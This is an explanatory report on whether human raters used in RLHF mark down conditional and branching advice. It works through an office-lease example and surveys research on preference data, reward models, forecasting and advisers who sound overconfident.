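# Do human raters penalize conditional and branching answers in advisory tasks?

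## What is a conditional answer, and how do ratings shape the advice an AI gives?

A conditional answer is a forecast or recommendation that depends on a named circumstance, such as "take the coast road if the pass has snow". How often an AI chatbot gives such answers depends partly on its training. The companies that build chatbots pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train the chatbots to produce more of what those people preferred. If these raters tend to mark conditional answers down, the training will push chatbots to leave conditions out, even for users who need them. Researchers have seldom tested for that tendency directly, and have more often studied how people react to an adviser who expresses doubt.

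### One question, six replies

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks a chatbot whether to sign a three-year lease on an office. The owner mentions one client's contract, which brings in much of the firm's income and comes up for renewal this year, but does not say whether the client has renewed. If the client renews, the firm will need the space and can afford it. If the client leaves, the firm will owe three years' rent on rooms it cannot fill. The owner's question is underspecified, which means that its best answer depends on a fact the asker has not given. The chatbot could reply in at least six ways.

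| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Single answer | "Sign the lease." |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not certain, but you should probably sign the lease." |
| Answer with a probability | "Sign the lease. I'd put the chance that it works out at 70%." |
| Conditional answer | "Sign the lease if your largest client renews." |
| Branching answer | "If your largest client renews, sign the lease. If not, ask the landlord for a one-year term." |
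| Clarifying question | "Has your largest client renewed yet?" |

The single answer gives one recommendation with no stated conditions, and the owner can act on it at once. But an adviser who says "sign" has either assumed that the client will renew or decided that the renewal does not matter, and the owner cannot tell which.

A hedge, which some studies call a weakener, is wording that lowers the speaker's commitment without naming a circumstance. The owner learns from it to rely less on the advice, but not how much less or what to find out. The 70% is an amount the owner can weigh against three years' rent. Including it makes this uncertain advice, meaning advice that states how uncertain the outcome is, whereas the hedge expresses the adviser's own doubt. Neither helps much when the client calls. If the 70% was really the chance of a renewal, the call makes it obsolete, but the owner can't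 tell that from the reply.

The conditional answer is still useful after the phone call, because it names the fact that decides the matter. But it gives no odds and covers only one of the two cases. "Sign if your client renews" includes no advice for when the client doesn't renew, though many readers will infer "otherwise don't". A branching answer fills that gap by giving a separate forecast or separate advice for each of two or more named circumstances, as scenario-style answers do. However, it is longer and leaves the last step to the owner.

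In a clarifying question, the adviser asks for the missing fact without giving any advice. Once the owner replies, the adviser can give a single answer that fits. This works only if the owner knows the fact, so while the client is still deciding, the adviser must use one of the other five forms. Real replies also mix the forms ("if your client renews, which I'd put at 70%, sign").

Computer scientists use much the same definition of a conditional answer. *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), a set of questions about British public policy, defines it as an answer plus a list of conditions that must apply for the answer to be true. In its example, a widow asks whether she can get help with funeral costs. The answer is yes if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and may be no if another close relative of her husband is in work. The scoring has a useful rule that a condition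 counts only if the asker's description leaves it open. By that rule, "sign if your client renews" would be a poor reply to an owner who had said the client renewed last week, and a rater would be right to mark it down.

A multi-interpretation answer is similar to a branching answer, but it covers several readings of a question rather than several states of the world. "Should I sign the lease?" has one reading, while a question about "football" has at least two. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) shows GPT-4 and Gemini each assuming one of them without asking. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "Overton response" for a reply that covers several readings. Such a reply can look just like a branching answer. In the template from *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions,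 each reading has its own preconditions, followed by its own answer. Evidence about one form is relevant to the other, but a rater may accept an answer that depends on what the question means and still dislike one that depends on what happens.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that newer language models still rarely ask users what they meant, even when they can recognize that a question is ambiguous. Anthropic's Claude models asked more often than the others.

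### How a rater's choice reaches the owner

The standard method for turning human judgements into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Raters, usually called annotators in the research literature, rank different outputs. If several people judged the same output, developers combine their rankings, for example by majority vote. They use the result to build a reward model, which can score any output. Then they use the scores to adjust the language model.

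In the first step, a rater might see the lease question with two replies below it, the single answer and the branching one, and pick the better. This produces a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label for the one the rater chose. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had sixteen annotators compare long research reports two at a time and choose one from each pair. The developers suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on a pair and flagged any that took under three. Annotators also wrote one to three sentences explaining their main reason, and the developers used these explanations for auditing but never for training.

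Other projects collect finer judgements and then discard most of the detail. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that let raters record how much better one answer was than the other. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers then dropped the ties and the weakest preferences, and treated every remaining comparison as binary and of equal weight.

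The label doesn't record why a rater rejected an answer, which matters for conditional answers. One rater might reject the branching lease reply because no landlord in town offers one-year terms, while another might agree with all of it but find it tiresome. The data would show the same rejection for both. Lambert stresses that a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown, so comparing two unconditional answers can teach a model nothing about conditions, however carefully the rater reads them.

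The reward model is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. The pairs don't include the raters' reasons, so any feature that correlates with being chosen can raise the score. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities combined in that number. If raters often reject answers that contain an "if", training can also raise the scores of answers without one.

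The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also have the chatbot write several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves, so a slant in the pairs can still reach the chatbot. Either way, strangers who did not face the owner's decision have shaped the advice the owner gets. Lambert considers it an open question whether labels that people make at work carry over to the people who use the product.

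Raters also usually see only the chatbot's next reply, and Zhang, Knox and Choi argue that this makes it hard for raters to judge the value of a clarifying question. They speculate that raters therefore favour complete answers that presume too much. The argument seems to apply to conditional answers too. "Sign if your largest client renews" helps the user when the client decides, which may be months after the rating.

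Once language models reached roughly the level of GPT-4, they could compare answers consistently enough for developers to use them as "AI judges" in place of human raters. According to Lambert, academic work finds that preference pairs labeled by AI perform about as well as those labeled by humans, though the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In testing, AI judges can score outputs cheaply in bulk, but people still create the tests and decide the correct answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a hybrid approach. Human annotators label a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human preferences label further pairs. In a second stage, two reward models help select more data without further human supervision. If the gold set is biased against conditional answers, that bias could spread to the data labeled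 and selected in both stages.

### Rating, choosing and following

Studies of advice measure at least three things, which summaries often conflate: how good someone thinks an answer is (rating), which adviser or answer they pick (choice), and whether they act on the advice (reliance). The owner might give the branching reply three stars out of five for being long-winded, but still go back to the same adviser next time and wait for the client's decision before signing. A study that recorded only ratings would miss both the choice and the reliance.

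Most experiments that measure people's preference for advice separately from its influence on them compare human with algorithmic advice. They show that preference and influence can differ, though they do not test conditional or hedged answers. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much advice from each source persuaded them. Persuasion depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own first estimate and how confident the adviser was relative to them. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people had to select an adviser before they could revise a forecast. They tended to select hybrids of human and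 algorithm, but those who did revised their beliefs no differently from those who selected another source.

The choice of measure can even reverse a result. Earlier studies gave conflicting results on whether showing people the outcomes of past forecasts makes them favour human judgement or algorithms. Harvey and De Baets (2024), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspected that this was because one group of studies had measured preferences and the other advice-taking. When they asked for preferences in the type of task used to study advice-taking, the conflict disappeared. How good people believe an adviser is also poorly predicts how much they rely on it. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, found that advice moved people's guesses in a paid task whatever they thought of its quality.

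A paid rater judges advice that somebody else will have to act on. The meta-analysis in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* finds that people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from a human, while those who only evaluated the content showed no significant preference. Raters and the people who act on advice could also react differently to conditions, with a rater bored by the one-year fallback and an owner grateful for it, but these results cannot establish that.

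None of the three measures shows whether the advice helped. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether the step-by-step plans people prefer are the ones that help them most. Their 126 users saw two AI-written plans for solving a maths or trivia question, picked the one they expected to help more, and then worked with one of the two, assigned at random. The plan most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Users did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had picked. The plans contained nothing conditional, and maths puzzles are very different from questions about leases. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low rating as proof that an answer was bad.

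### What would count as a penalty

Raters penalize conditional answers if they rate them lower than unconditional answers of equal content, correctness and length. When raters compare two such answers directly, they penalize the conditional one if they choose it less often than the other.

Holding those things equal is difficult. "Sign the lease, because your largest client will renew" and "Sign the lease if your largest client renews" recommend the same act, name the same client and are about the same length, but the first asserts the renewal while the second makes the advice depend on it. The test needs a case where the client does go on to renew, so that both replies are correct, but where the raters don't know this yet, so that the condition is worth stating. Even then the match is imperfect, because the first reply contains a forecast that the second lacks. Branching answers are harder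 still to match, because they include a second piece of advice and so are longer.

Length alone can change how raters judge an answer. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three annotators considered each of 100 ambiguous questions and compared answering a clarifying question to get one fitting answer with getting the answers to every interpretation at once. They favoured clarification on more of the questions. All three favoured the full set of answers only when a question had at most three interpretations, and the paper's explanation is that more interpretations mean more text to read. The annotators may therefore have objected to the amount of text rather than the form of the answer. Length does not always count against an answer, though. Balepur and colleagues found that users preferred plans with fewer steps, while the AI models that judged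 the same plans preferred more steps on trivia questions.

Few studies come near the standard set out above, so much of the available evidence is indirect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the worry in a typical way, saying that a labeler "may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong". It doesn't report how often this happens, and it concerns confidence, not conditions. Outsiders cannot easily measure the frequency themselves because, Lambert reports, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from studies of hedges and expressed doubt. Their findings apply to the lease only if people hear "if your largest client renews" as a sign that the adviser is unsure, and they might equally hear it as a sign that the adviser knows what the decision depends on.

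## When does a condition improve advice, and why might an adviser leave it out?

A rater who marks down a conditional answer makes a mistake only if the condition would have helped the person who asked. So it helps to work out how useful a condition is before asking whether raters penalize it. The calculation is short for the owner deciding on the lease.

### What the condition is worth to the owner

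Suppose signing the lease is worth +100 to the owner if the largest client renews and −80 if the client leaves. Not signing is worth 0, and the probability that the client renews is 0.6. An owner who follows the advice "sign the lease" gets an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. An owner who can wait for the client's decision and follows the advice "sign if your largest client renews" gets 100 if the client renews and 0 if the client leaves, for an average of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The condition adds 32 because it removes a 40% chance of losing 80.

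How much the condition adds depends on how uncertain the fact is. If renewal were 95% likely, the condition would add only 4, because "sign" would nearly always turn out right. It would add the most, about 44, if the chance of renewal were four in nine, because signing without knowing and not signing would then be equally good bets. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from the research organization RAND, uses a similar principle to identify the drivers that matter most in a scenario, which should be both important to the decision and uncertain.

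The gain disappears if every branch recommends the same act. Suppose the owner could sublet the rooms, so that the lease was worth +10 even without the client. Signing would then be right in both cases, and the advice would be worth 64 on average with or without the condition. The condition would still improve a forecast of the firm's income, which depends heavily on the renewal, but it would not improve the decision.

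It also disappears if the owner cannot learn the fact in time. If the landlord wants an answer today, the owner's best option is to sign, with an expected value of 28. "Sign if your client renews" may do worse, because an owner who takes it literally will not sign and gets 0. On that reading, the conditional answer beats plain "sign" only if the owner has at least a 47% chance of hearing from the client before the deadline. Adding a default fixes this. "Sign if your client renews; if you have to decide today, sign anyway" is worth 60 when the news comes in time and 28 when it doesn't, so it is never worth less than plain "sign".

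Mistakes reduce the gain more slowly. An owner who misreads the client's intentions one time in ten, in either direction, still averages about 51. The condition would stop helping only if the error rate reached about 35%.

A rater who sees only the owner's question doesn't know whether the landlord will wait. One careful rater might assume so and prefer the conditional answer, while another assumes a deadline and prefers "sign". Neither would be biased against conditions. To detect a real penalty, researchers have to tell raters that the fact is still unknown, that the owner can learn it in time, and that the right decision depends on it.

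### Branches without odds

The advice "If your client renews, you will fill the office, and if not, you will have empty rooms" is true, but the owner already knew it. Branches like these are of little use to someone who must decide before finding out which will happen, because that person needs to know how likely each one is.

*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) shows how to combine the branches into one forecast. A forecaster estimates the chance of an event if the condition holds and if it fails, then weights each estimate by the chance of that case. Suppose the lease has a 90% chance of working out if the client renews and a 40% chance if not. If the chance of renewal is 60%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. An owner who hears all three numbers can work out the 70% today and replace it with 90% or 40% after the call.

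If the forecast is the same in both branches, the condition carries no information and the adviser can drop it. Molly measures this with mutual information, which is zero when learning one fact reveals nothing about another. At a small forecasting event in 2023, half the participants wrote questions that might bear on a hard long-range forecast, and the other half judged the questions by making forecasts. The judges also received questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which ones came from the model. On average, the model's questions scored as more informative than the people's. The test was tiny and the model is old, but the result suggests that finding useful conditions is not the main difficulty for an AI.

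Forecasters have long objected to scenarios given without likelihoods. The political scientist Philip Tetlock and the forecasting writer J. Peter Scoblic complained that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful" (quoted in Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). They thought single forecasts were too narrow. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), they propose combining the two, so that each scenario comes with a judgement of how likely it is.

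An answer that covers every case without saying how likely each one is is also hard to prove wrong, because one of its cases is bound to happen. Its advice or forecast for a case can still be wrong, but only if that case happens. The forecasting site Metaculus scores conditional forecasts on this basis. In an example from its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below a trillion dollars in market value if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores the 44% like any other forecast and ignores the 56%, so a forecaster could have entered any number there without affecting their score.

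Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) define the distinction precisely in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They call a conditional forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for every condition that could actually occur, "counterfactually correct" if it is right for those that could not, and "correct" if it is both. Their example is the UN climate panel's projections of global temperature under different levels of air pollution, at most one of which the world will follow.

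They also show that a conditional forecast is sometimes the only kind that can be right. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid cases above one half, and that distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so any unconditional forecast turns out wrong. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct. But if officials order distancing because of it, nobody can observe what would have happened without distancing.

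Scoring gets even harder when the forecast influences which branch occurs, because a forecaster can then gain by steering people towards the branch that is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward honest conditional forecasts in such settings. A related problem arises in decision markets, where forecasters predict the result of each available act and a decision-maker then picks one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always picking the act with the best forecast does not reliably reward honesty, but a rule that gives every act some chance of being picked can. Owners won't decide at random whether to sign a three-year lease, so an adviser who warns against signing will seldom find out whether the warning was right.

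Even when a branch's condition is met, people can still dispute whether the forecast was wrong. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts defended their failed conditional forecasts by insisting that the predicted outcome had nearly happened, so they had been almost right. A rater familiar with punditry might reasonably suspect that a string of "ifs" is a way to avoid being proved wrong. That suspicion is fair when the branches are vague and come without odds, but much less fair for advice like "sign if your largest client renews, which I'd put at 60%", because the owner can check the 60% against a record of similar estimates and the advice against what happens to the lease.

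### Davies's model of simple advice

So far the adviser has cared only about the owner's result. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models an expert who also wants to look competent. Because the model deals with conditions rather than expressed doubt, it is unusually close to this report's question, but it is purely theoretical and has no data on how people behave.

An expert tells an advisee whether to take an action that is equally likely to be good or bad. The expert can offer a simple rule, "take the action", or a complex rule, "take the action if and only if this condition holds". In this report's terms, the simple rule is a single answer, and the complex rule is a conditional answer that also says what to do when the condition fails. The condition helps predict whether the action is good only if the expert is competent. Neither the expert nor the advisee knows whether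 the expert is competent, and both start with the same belief, π₀, that the expert is.

How well the competent expert's condition tracks the right action depends on its covariance with the action's being good, written σ, which can be anything above 0 up to 0.25. At 0.25 the condition predicts perfectly. The chance of the right action is then:

- 0.5 under the simple rule, whoever gives it;
- 0.5 + 2σ under a competent expert's complex rule, and 0.5 under an incompetent expert's;
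- 0.5 + 2σπ₀ under the complex rule on average, since the expert is competent with probability π₀.

The advisee follows the advice, sees the outcome, and uses Bayes' rule to update the belief that the expert is competent. If the expert gave the simple rule, the belief stays at π₀ whatever the outcome, because competent and incompetent experts do equally well with that rule. If the expert gave the complex rule, the belief rises to (1 + 4σ)π₀ / (1 + 4σπ₀) when the action was right and falls to (1 − 4σ)π₀ / (1 − 4σπ₀) when it was wrong.

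The expert earns 1 when the advisee takes the right action, plus a reputation payoff that grows with the final belief in the expert's competence. The possible rise and fall in belief average out to exactly π₀, so the complex rule replaces a certain reputation with a gamble that has the same mean. If the payoff is linear in the belief, the gamble does not change the expected reputation payoff, and the expert gives the condition because it is more accurate. If the payoff is convex, a rise gains more than an equal fall loses, so the expert prefers the gamble. If it is concave, a fall loses more than an equal rise gains, so the expert has to weigh the extra accuracy against the risk to reputation and may leave the condition out.

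In this example, σ = 0.2 and π₀ = 0.25, so competent experts are rare but their conditions are good. The reputation payoff is w times the square root of the belief, which is concave, and w sets how much the expert cares about reputation.

| | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right action | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Belief in competence if right | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Belief in competence if wrong | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
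| Average reputation payoff | 0.500w | 0.467w |
| Average total payoff | 0.50 + 0.500w | 0.60 + 0.467w |

By giving the condition, the expert gains 0.1 in accuracy but loses about 0.0326w in reputation, so the expert gives it only when w is below about 3.07. Above that threshold, the expert just says "take the action" and leaves out a condition that would have raised the advisee's chances from 50% to 60%.

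An expert could plausibly value reputation three times as much as being right, because the comparison is with accuracy on only one piece of advice. Davies points out that a fairly patient expert who expects to advise on ten more occasions would value those future accuracy payoffs at about 7.6 times today's.

A weaker condition is safer for the expert to give. With σ = 0.1 instead of 0.2, the same formulas give a threshold of about 8.3. The condition helps the advisee less, but a wrong outcome is also weaker evidence about the expert. So over a wide range of w, the expert would share the weaker condition and withhold the stronger one.

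Davies also considers an expert who keeps the job only if the advisee's belief stays at or above some cut-off. If the cut-off is the starting belief of 25%, the expert loses the job after one wrong outcome under the complex rule. In the worked example, the expert then gives the condition only if the job is worth no more than 0.25, a quarter of the payoff for being right once. The advisee can get the expert to give the condition by promising to keep the expert on after a bad result, or by making clear from the start that the consultation is a one-off, because the outcome then no longer affects the expert's future.

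Davies assumes that the advisee doesn't know which conditions are relevant, and so can't blame the expert for leaving one out. This fits a patient who has never heard of the symptom that should change the treatment, but it fits the owner deciding on the lease badly, because the owner brought up the client. If the adviser says "sign" and the client then leaves, the adviser has obviously ignored something. Davies's argument is therefore strongest for conditions the asker did not think of, which are also the ones where good advice can add the most.

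The other assumption is that the advisee finds the complex rule no harder to read or apply than the simple one. Davies assumes this deliberately, because a large enough demand on the advisee's attention could explain any omission, and the aim was to show that experts may simplify even when complexity requires no extra effort from the advisee. In real advice, the burden on the reader may still be the bigger reason for leaving conditions out.

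### The price of "I don't know"

*I Don’t Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models expressed doubt using a decision-maker who consults an expert on a question that may have no answer yet, such as whether a little-studied chemical is harmful. Only a competent expert can learn the truth, and only if the question is answerable. Some experts who don't know are therefore competent but were asked an unanswerable question, and the decision-maker can't tell them from the incompetent ones.

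If half of all experts are competent and half of all questions are answerable, an honest expert who doesn't know the answer is competent with probability one third. Saying "I don't know" therefore lowers the decision-maker's belief that the expert is competent from one half to one third. In their working paper, Backus and Little (2018) illustrate the pressure to sound certain with a story about the basketball executive Daryl Morey, who interviewed at the consultancy McKinsey. The interviewers complained that Morey was not certain enough. He said that this was because he wasn't certain, and they replied that clients were paying half a million dollars a year for someone who was.

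Backus and Little show that checking whether experts turn out to be right does not stop them from guessing if they care only about reputation. When a question is impossible to answer, a competent expert can guess no better than an incompetent one, so a wrong guess reveals only that the expert didn't know, which "I don't know" would also have revealed. In the example, admitting ignorance leaves the expert's reputation at a third. If everyone else is honest and the two possible truths are equally likely, half the time a guess raises it to 1, and otherwise it is no lower than a third, so the expert guesses.

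Checking whether the question was answerable does help. A competent expert can say that a question has no answer, confident that the check will confirm it. An incompetent expert who bluffs risks claiming to know something that nobody could have known. If experts also care at least slightly about the decision itself, honesty can be in every expert's interest as long as the share of answerable questions is no more than p/(1 + p), where p is the share of competent experts. If half the experts are competent, that limit is one third. If half the questions are also answerable, and the two possible answers are equally likely, competent experts still admit when they don't know, but incompetent experts bluff half the time. Backus and Little suggest that decision-makers could run this check by consulting several experts, or by having people with some training in research methods do the evaluating.

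A conditional answer differs from "I don't know" because it explains why the outcome is open. "It depends on the renewal, and nobody can know that until March" gives a reason the owner can check. That reason is close to the one thing Backus and Little's competent experts know and the incompetent ones don't. Davies goes further and assumes that including conditions makes an expert look more confident. In that model, giving a simple rule amounts to pretending not to know.

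### Do the models explain a penalty in ratings?

Davies's model cannot by itself explain why raters would penalize conditional answers, because in the model opinions of the expert change only after the advisee has acted and both have seen the outcome. A rater comparing two replies to the lease question usually judges them before anyone has acted on the advice. At that point in the worked example, the believed probability that the expert is competent is 25% whether the rule is simple or complex. Davies also tries a version in which experts know their own competence and there is a cut-off for keeping the job. In equilibrium, incompetent experts copy whatever competent ones do, so the choice of rule still reveals nothing about competence before the outcome. A rater in the model who cared about accuracy would prefer the complex rule, which is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple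 one.

The mechanism could still affect a chatbot without paid raters marking down an "if" on sight. Language models learn from what human experts have written before any rater sees the models' answers, so if experts leave conditions out to protect themselves, a model could pick up the habit. Feedback can also come after the outcome, as when a user presses the thumbs-down button weeks later, when the client has left, or a developer trains a model on resolved forecasts.

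In other models, speaking before the outcome is known does harm the adviser. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, study an analyst who chooses when to make a prediction. They find that any report hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, while silence slowly improves it. But this happens with every prediction, so it gives no reason to prefer a single answer to a conditional one.

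The timing in Backus and Little's model fits rating better, because saying "I don't know" can lower an expert's reputation immediately. In the version closest to a rater's job, the decision-maker never learns anything beyond what the expert says. Experts who care only about reputation then all talk the same way, whatever they know, so their answers carry no information. A rater who understood this would neither reward confident answers nor penalize doubtful ones. Raters would penalize doubt only if they took confidence as a sign of knowledge, even though anyone can fake confidence.

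Conditions would lose marks in the same way only if raters also took "if your largest client renews" as an admission of ignorance. Backus and Little's working paper mentions a different explanation, from the economist Charles Manski, that does not involve reputation. Manski suggests that experts hide uncertainty because they expect decision-makers to be unwilling or unable to cope with it. If experts are right, raters could dislike a branching answer because it gives them more to think about, even while believing that the writer knows the subject well.

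## Do people prefer advisers who sound certain?

When people cannot check an adviser's record, they tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and they usually rate a confident adviser above one who admits to being unsure. But stating how uncertain the outcome is, with a probability or a range, rarely lowers the ratings and sometimes raises them. The experiments in this section varied either the adviser's doubt or the stated uncertainty of the outcome. None gave people advice of the form "if X, do A; if Y, do B", so they provide only indirect evidence about conditional answers.

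### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the tendency to judge how much an adviser knows by how confident they sound. Price and Stone tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely a set of stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance of rising did rise about 70% of the time. The other predicted the direction correctly just as often but gave probabilities that were too extreme for that record. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

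The students believed that the overconfident adviser knew more, so they were not knowingly choosing confidence over accuracy. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought each had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser they preferred.

An invented example shows how such a preference could hurt clients. Suppose both advisers get the direction right for 16 of the 24 stocks, but the calibrated adviser always puts 67% on the favoured direction and the overconfident one always puts 90% on it. A standard score for probability forecasts is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The calibrated adviser scores 0.22 and the overconfident one 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% for every stock. A client who only wants to know which stocks to buy does equally well with either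 adviser, but a client deciding how much to stake on each would do better with the calibrated one.

Both advisers in Price and Stone's experiments gave probabilities, so the experiments compare bold numbers with cautious ones. They don't show how people react to an adviser who gives no number, such as one who says "I'm not sure".

Trusting confident people is often sensible. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018), Pulford, Colman and colleagues had pairs of people settle on an answer together. Members with strong evidence spoke first on almost three times as many trials as members with weak evidence. Whoever spoke first tended to persuade the other, even when the speaker's evidence was weak. This pattern was much the same whether the pairs talked face to face or by computer, which suggests that people pick up confidence mainly from words and makes the finding relevant to written answers.

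In two experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers who tried to sell their advice were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell it. The advisers competed with one another in the first experiment, and each was paired with a customer in the second. Competition made them more overconfident, and a third experiment found that it did so even when some advisers were better than others. Raters who compare two AI answers also choose between competing advisers, though they don't pay for the answer they pick.

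Some of the exaggeration seems deliberate. In their review of this research in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons cite Van Zant (2022), among others, as evidence that people overstate their confidence partly to make a good impression, and that their reasons for doing so may have some basis in reality.

### When people can check the adviser

An overconfident adviser takes a risk, because a confident mistake looks worse than a tentative one. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested how much this matters when people can and can't see the mistakes. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their guess. More accurate guesses earned them more tickets for a prize draw. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and a percentage for their confidence in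 it, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. The researchers separately varied whether the adviser was right.

In the first experiment, 184 participants guessed people's weights and then learned the true weights. Confidence raised an accurate adviser's average credibility rating from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered an inaccurate adviser's from 2.84 to 2.23. How far participants moved their guesses towards the adviser's depended mainly on whether the advice had been right, and confidence had no significant effect.

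The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied access to information about the adviser's accuracy. One group got it for free, another never got it, and a third could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to get it. Participants who never got it rated confident advisers higher than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20), whether or not the confident advisers were right. They also moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate, compared with 60% for an unconfident one.

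When people had to pay for feedback, confidence made no significant difference to ratings, but people still moved 77% of the way towards confident advisers and only 54% towards unconfident ones. They were also less likely to check confident advisers, who most needed checking. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

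A rater who judges a forecast or a plan is usually like the group without feedback, so confident answers should get somewhat better ratings. But the gap of 0.34 points was small compared with the effect of known accuracy. With free feedback, accurate advisers averaged 4.34 and inaccurate ones 2.69. A rater who can check some of the facts in an answer may therefore care more about their accuracy than about the answer's tone.

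The experiment also provides little evidence about how people react to "it depends". The weight of a person in a photograph is a fact that somebody already knows, and Sah and colleagues told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, so an adviser who is 30% confident knows less than one who is 95% confident. But with the office lease, an adviser could know everything that can be known today and still be unable to say whether the client will renew.

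### Doubtful advisers and uncertain advice

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty is "not what people and organizations want" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020). Gaertig and Simmons suspected that earlier research had confused advisers who seem unsure with advice that describes an uncertain event. They separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants.

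In the first six studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Before each prediction they received advice, supposedly from a different person each time. The advice was always good, because the researchers took it from betting markets, and only the wording varied. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. The table combines results from Chicago Booth Review's summary with those quoted in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist who produces population projections.

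| Wording | What it expresses | Rating compared with a plain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure but ..." | The adviser's doubt | Lower |
| "I am very confident that ..." | The adviser's confidence | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that ..." | The adviser's confidence, as a number | About the same |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | A hedge | Lower |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | Uncertain advice, in words | Not lower |
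| "There is a 57% chance ..." | Uncertain advice, as a probability | Higher |
| "... between 197 and 217 points" | Uncertain advice, as a range | Not lower |

Participants rated advisers lower for saying "I am not sure", but not for giving a 57% chance, even though 57% is only slightly better than a coin toss. They were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice when making their own predictions.

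"Probably" lowered ratings but "more likely" did not, even though they mean much the same thing. Perhaps "the Cubs will probably win" sounds like a prediction the speaker is backing away from, while "the Cubs are more likely to win" sounds like a statement about the two teams. People may also want a number once an adviser admits to uncertainty, but that would not explain why "more likely" did not lower ratings.

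The last two studies are the closest to a preference pair, because they asked people to choose between two advisers. When one adviser gave plain predictions and the other gave approximate chances ("about a 57% chance"), 83.8% of participants chose the adviser who gave chances if that adviser came first, and 82.4% did if that adviser came second. An adviser who used "more likely" also did better than one who gave plain predictions.

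This is compatible with Price and Stone's finding that students preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities. Price and Stone compared one set of probabilities with another, while Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions. A person could prefer 80% to 60% and also prefer 60% to "the Cubs will win", because a flat prediction about a ball game isn't believable. In a laboratory study, Gaertig and Simmons found that people preferred uncertain advice to certain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher. Advisers who give probabilities therefore gain less from doing so when the chances are close to even, which is also when the number is least useful for making a decision.

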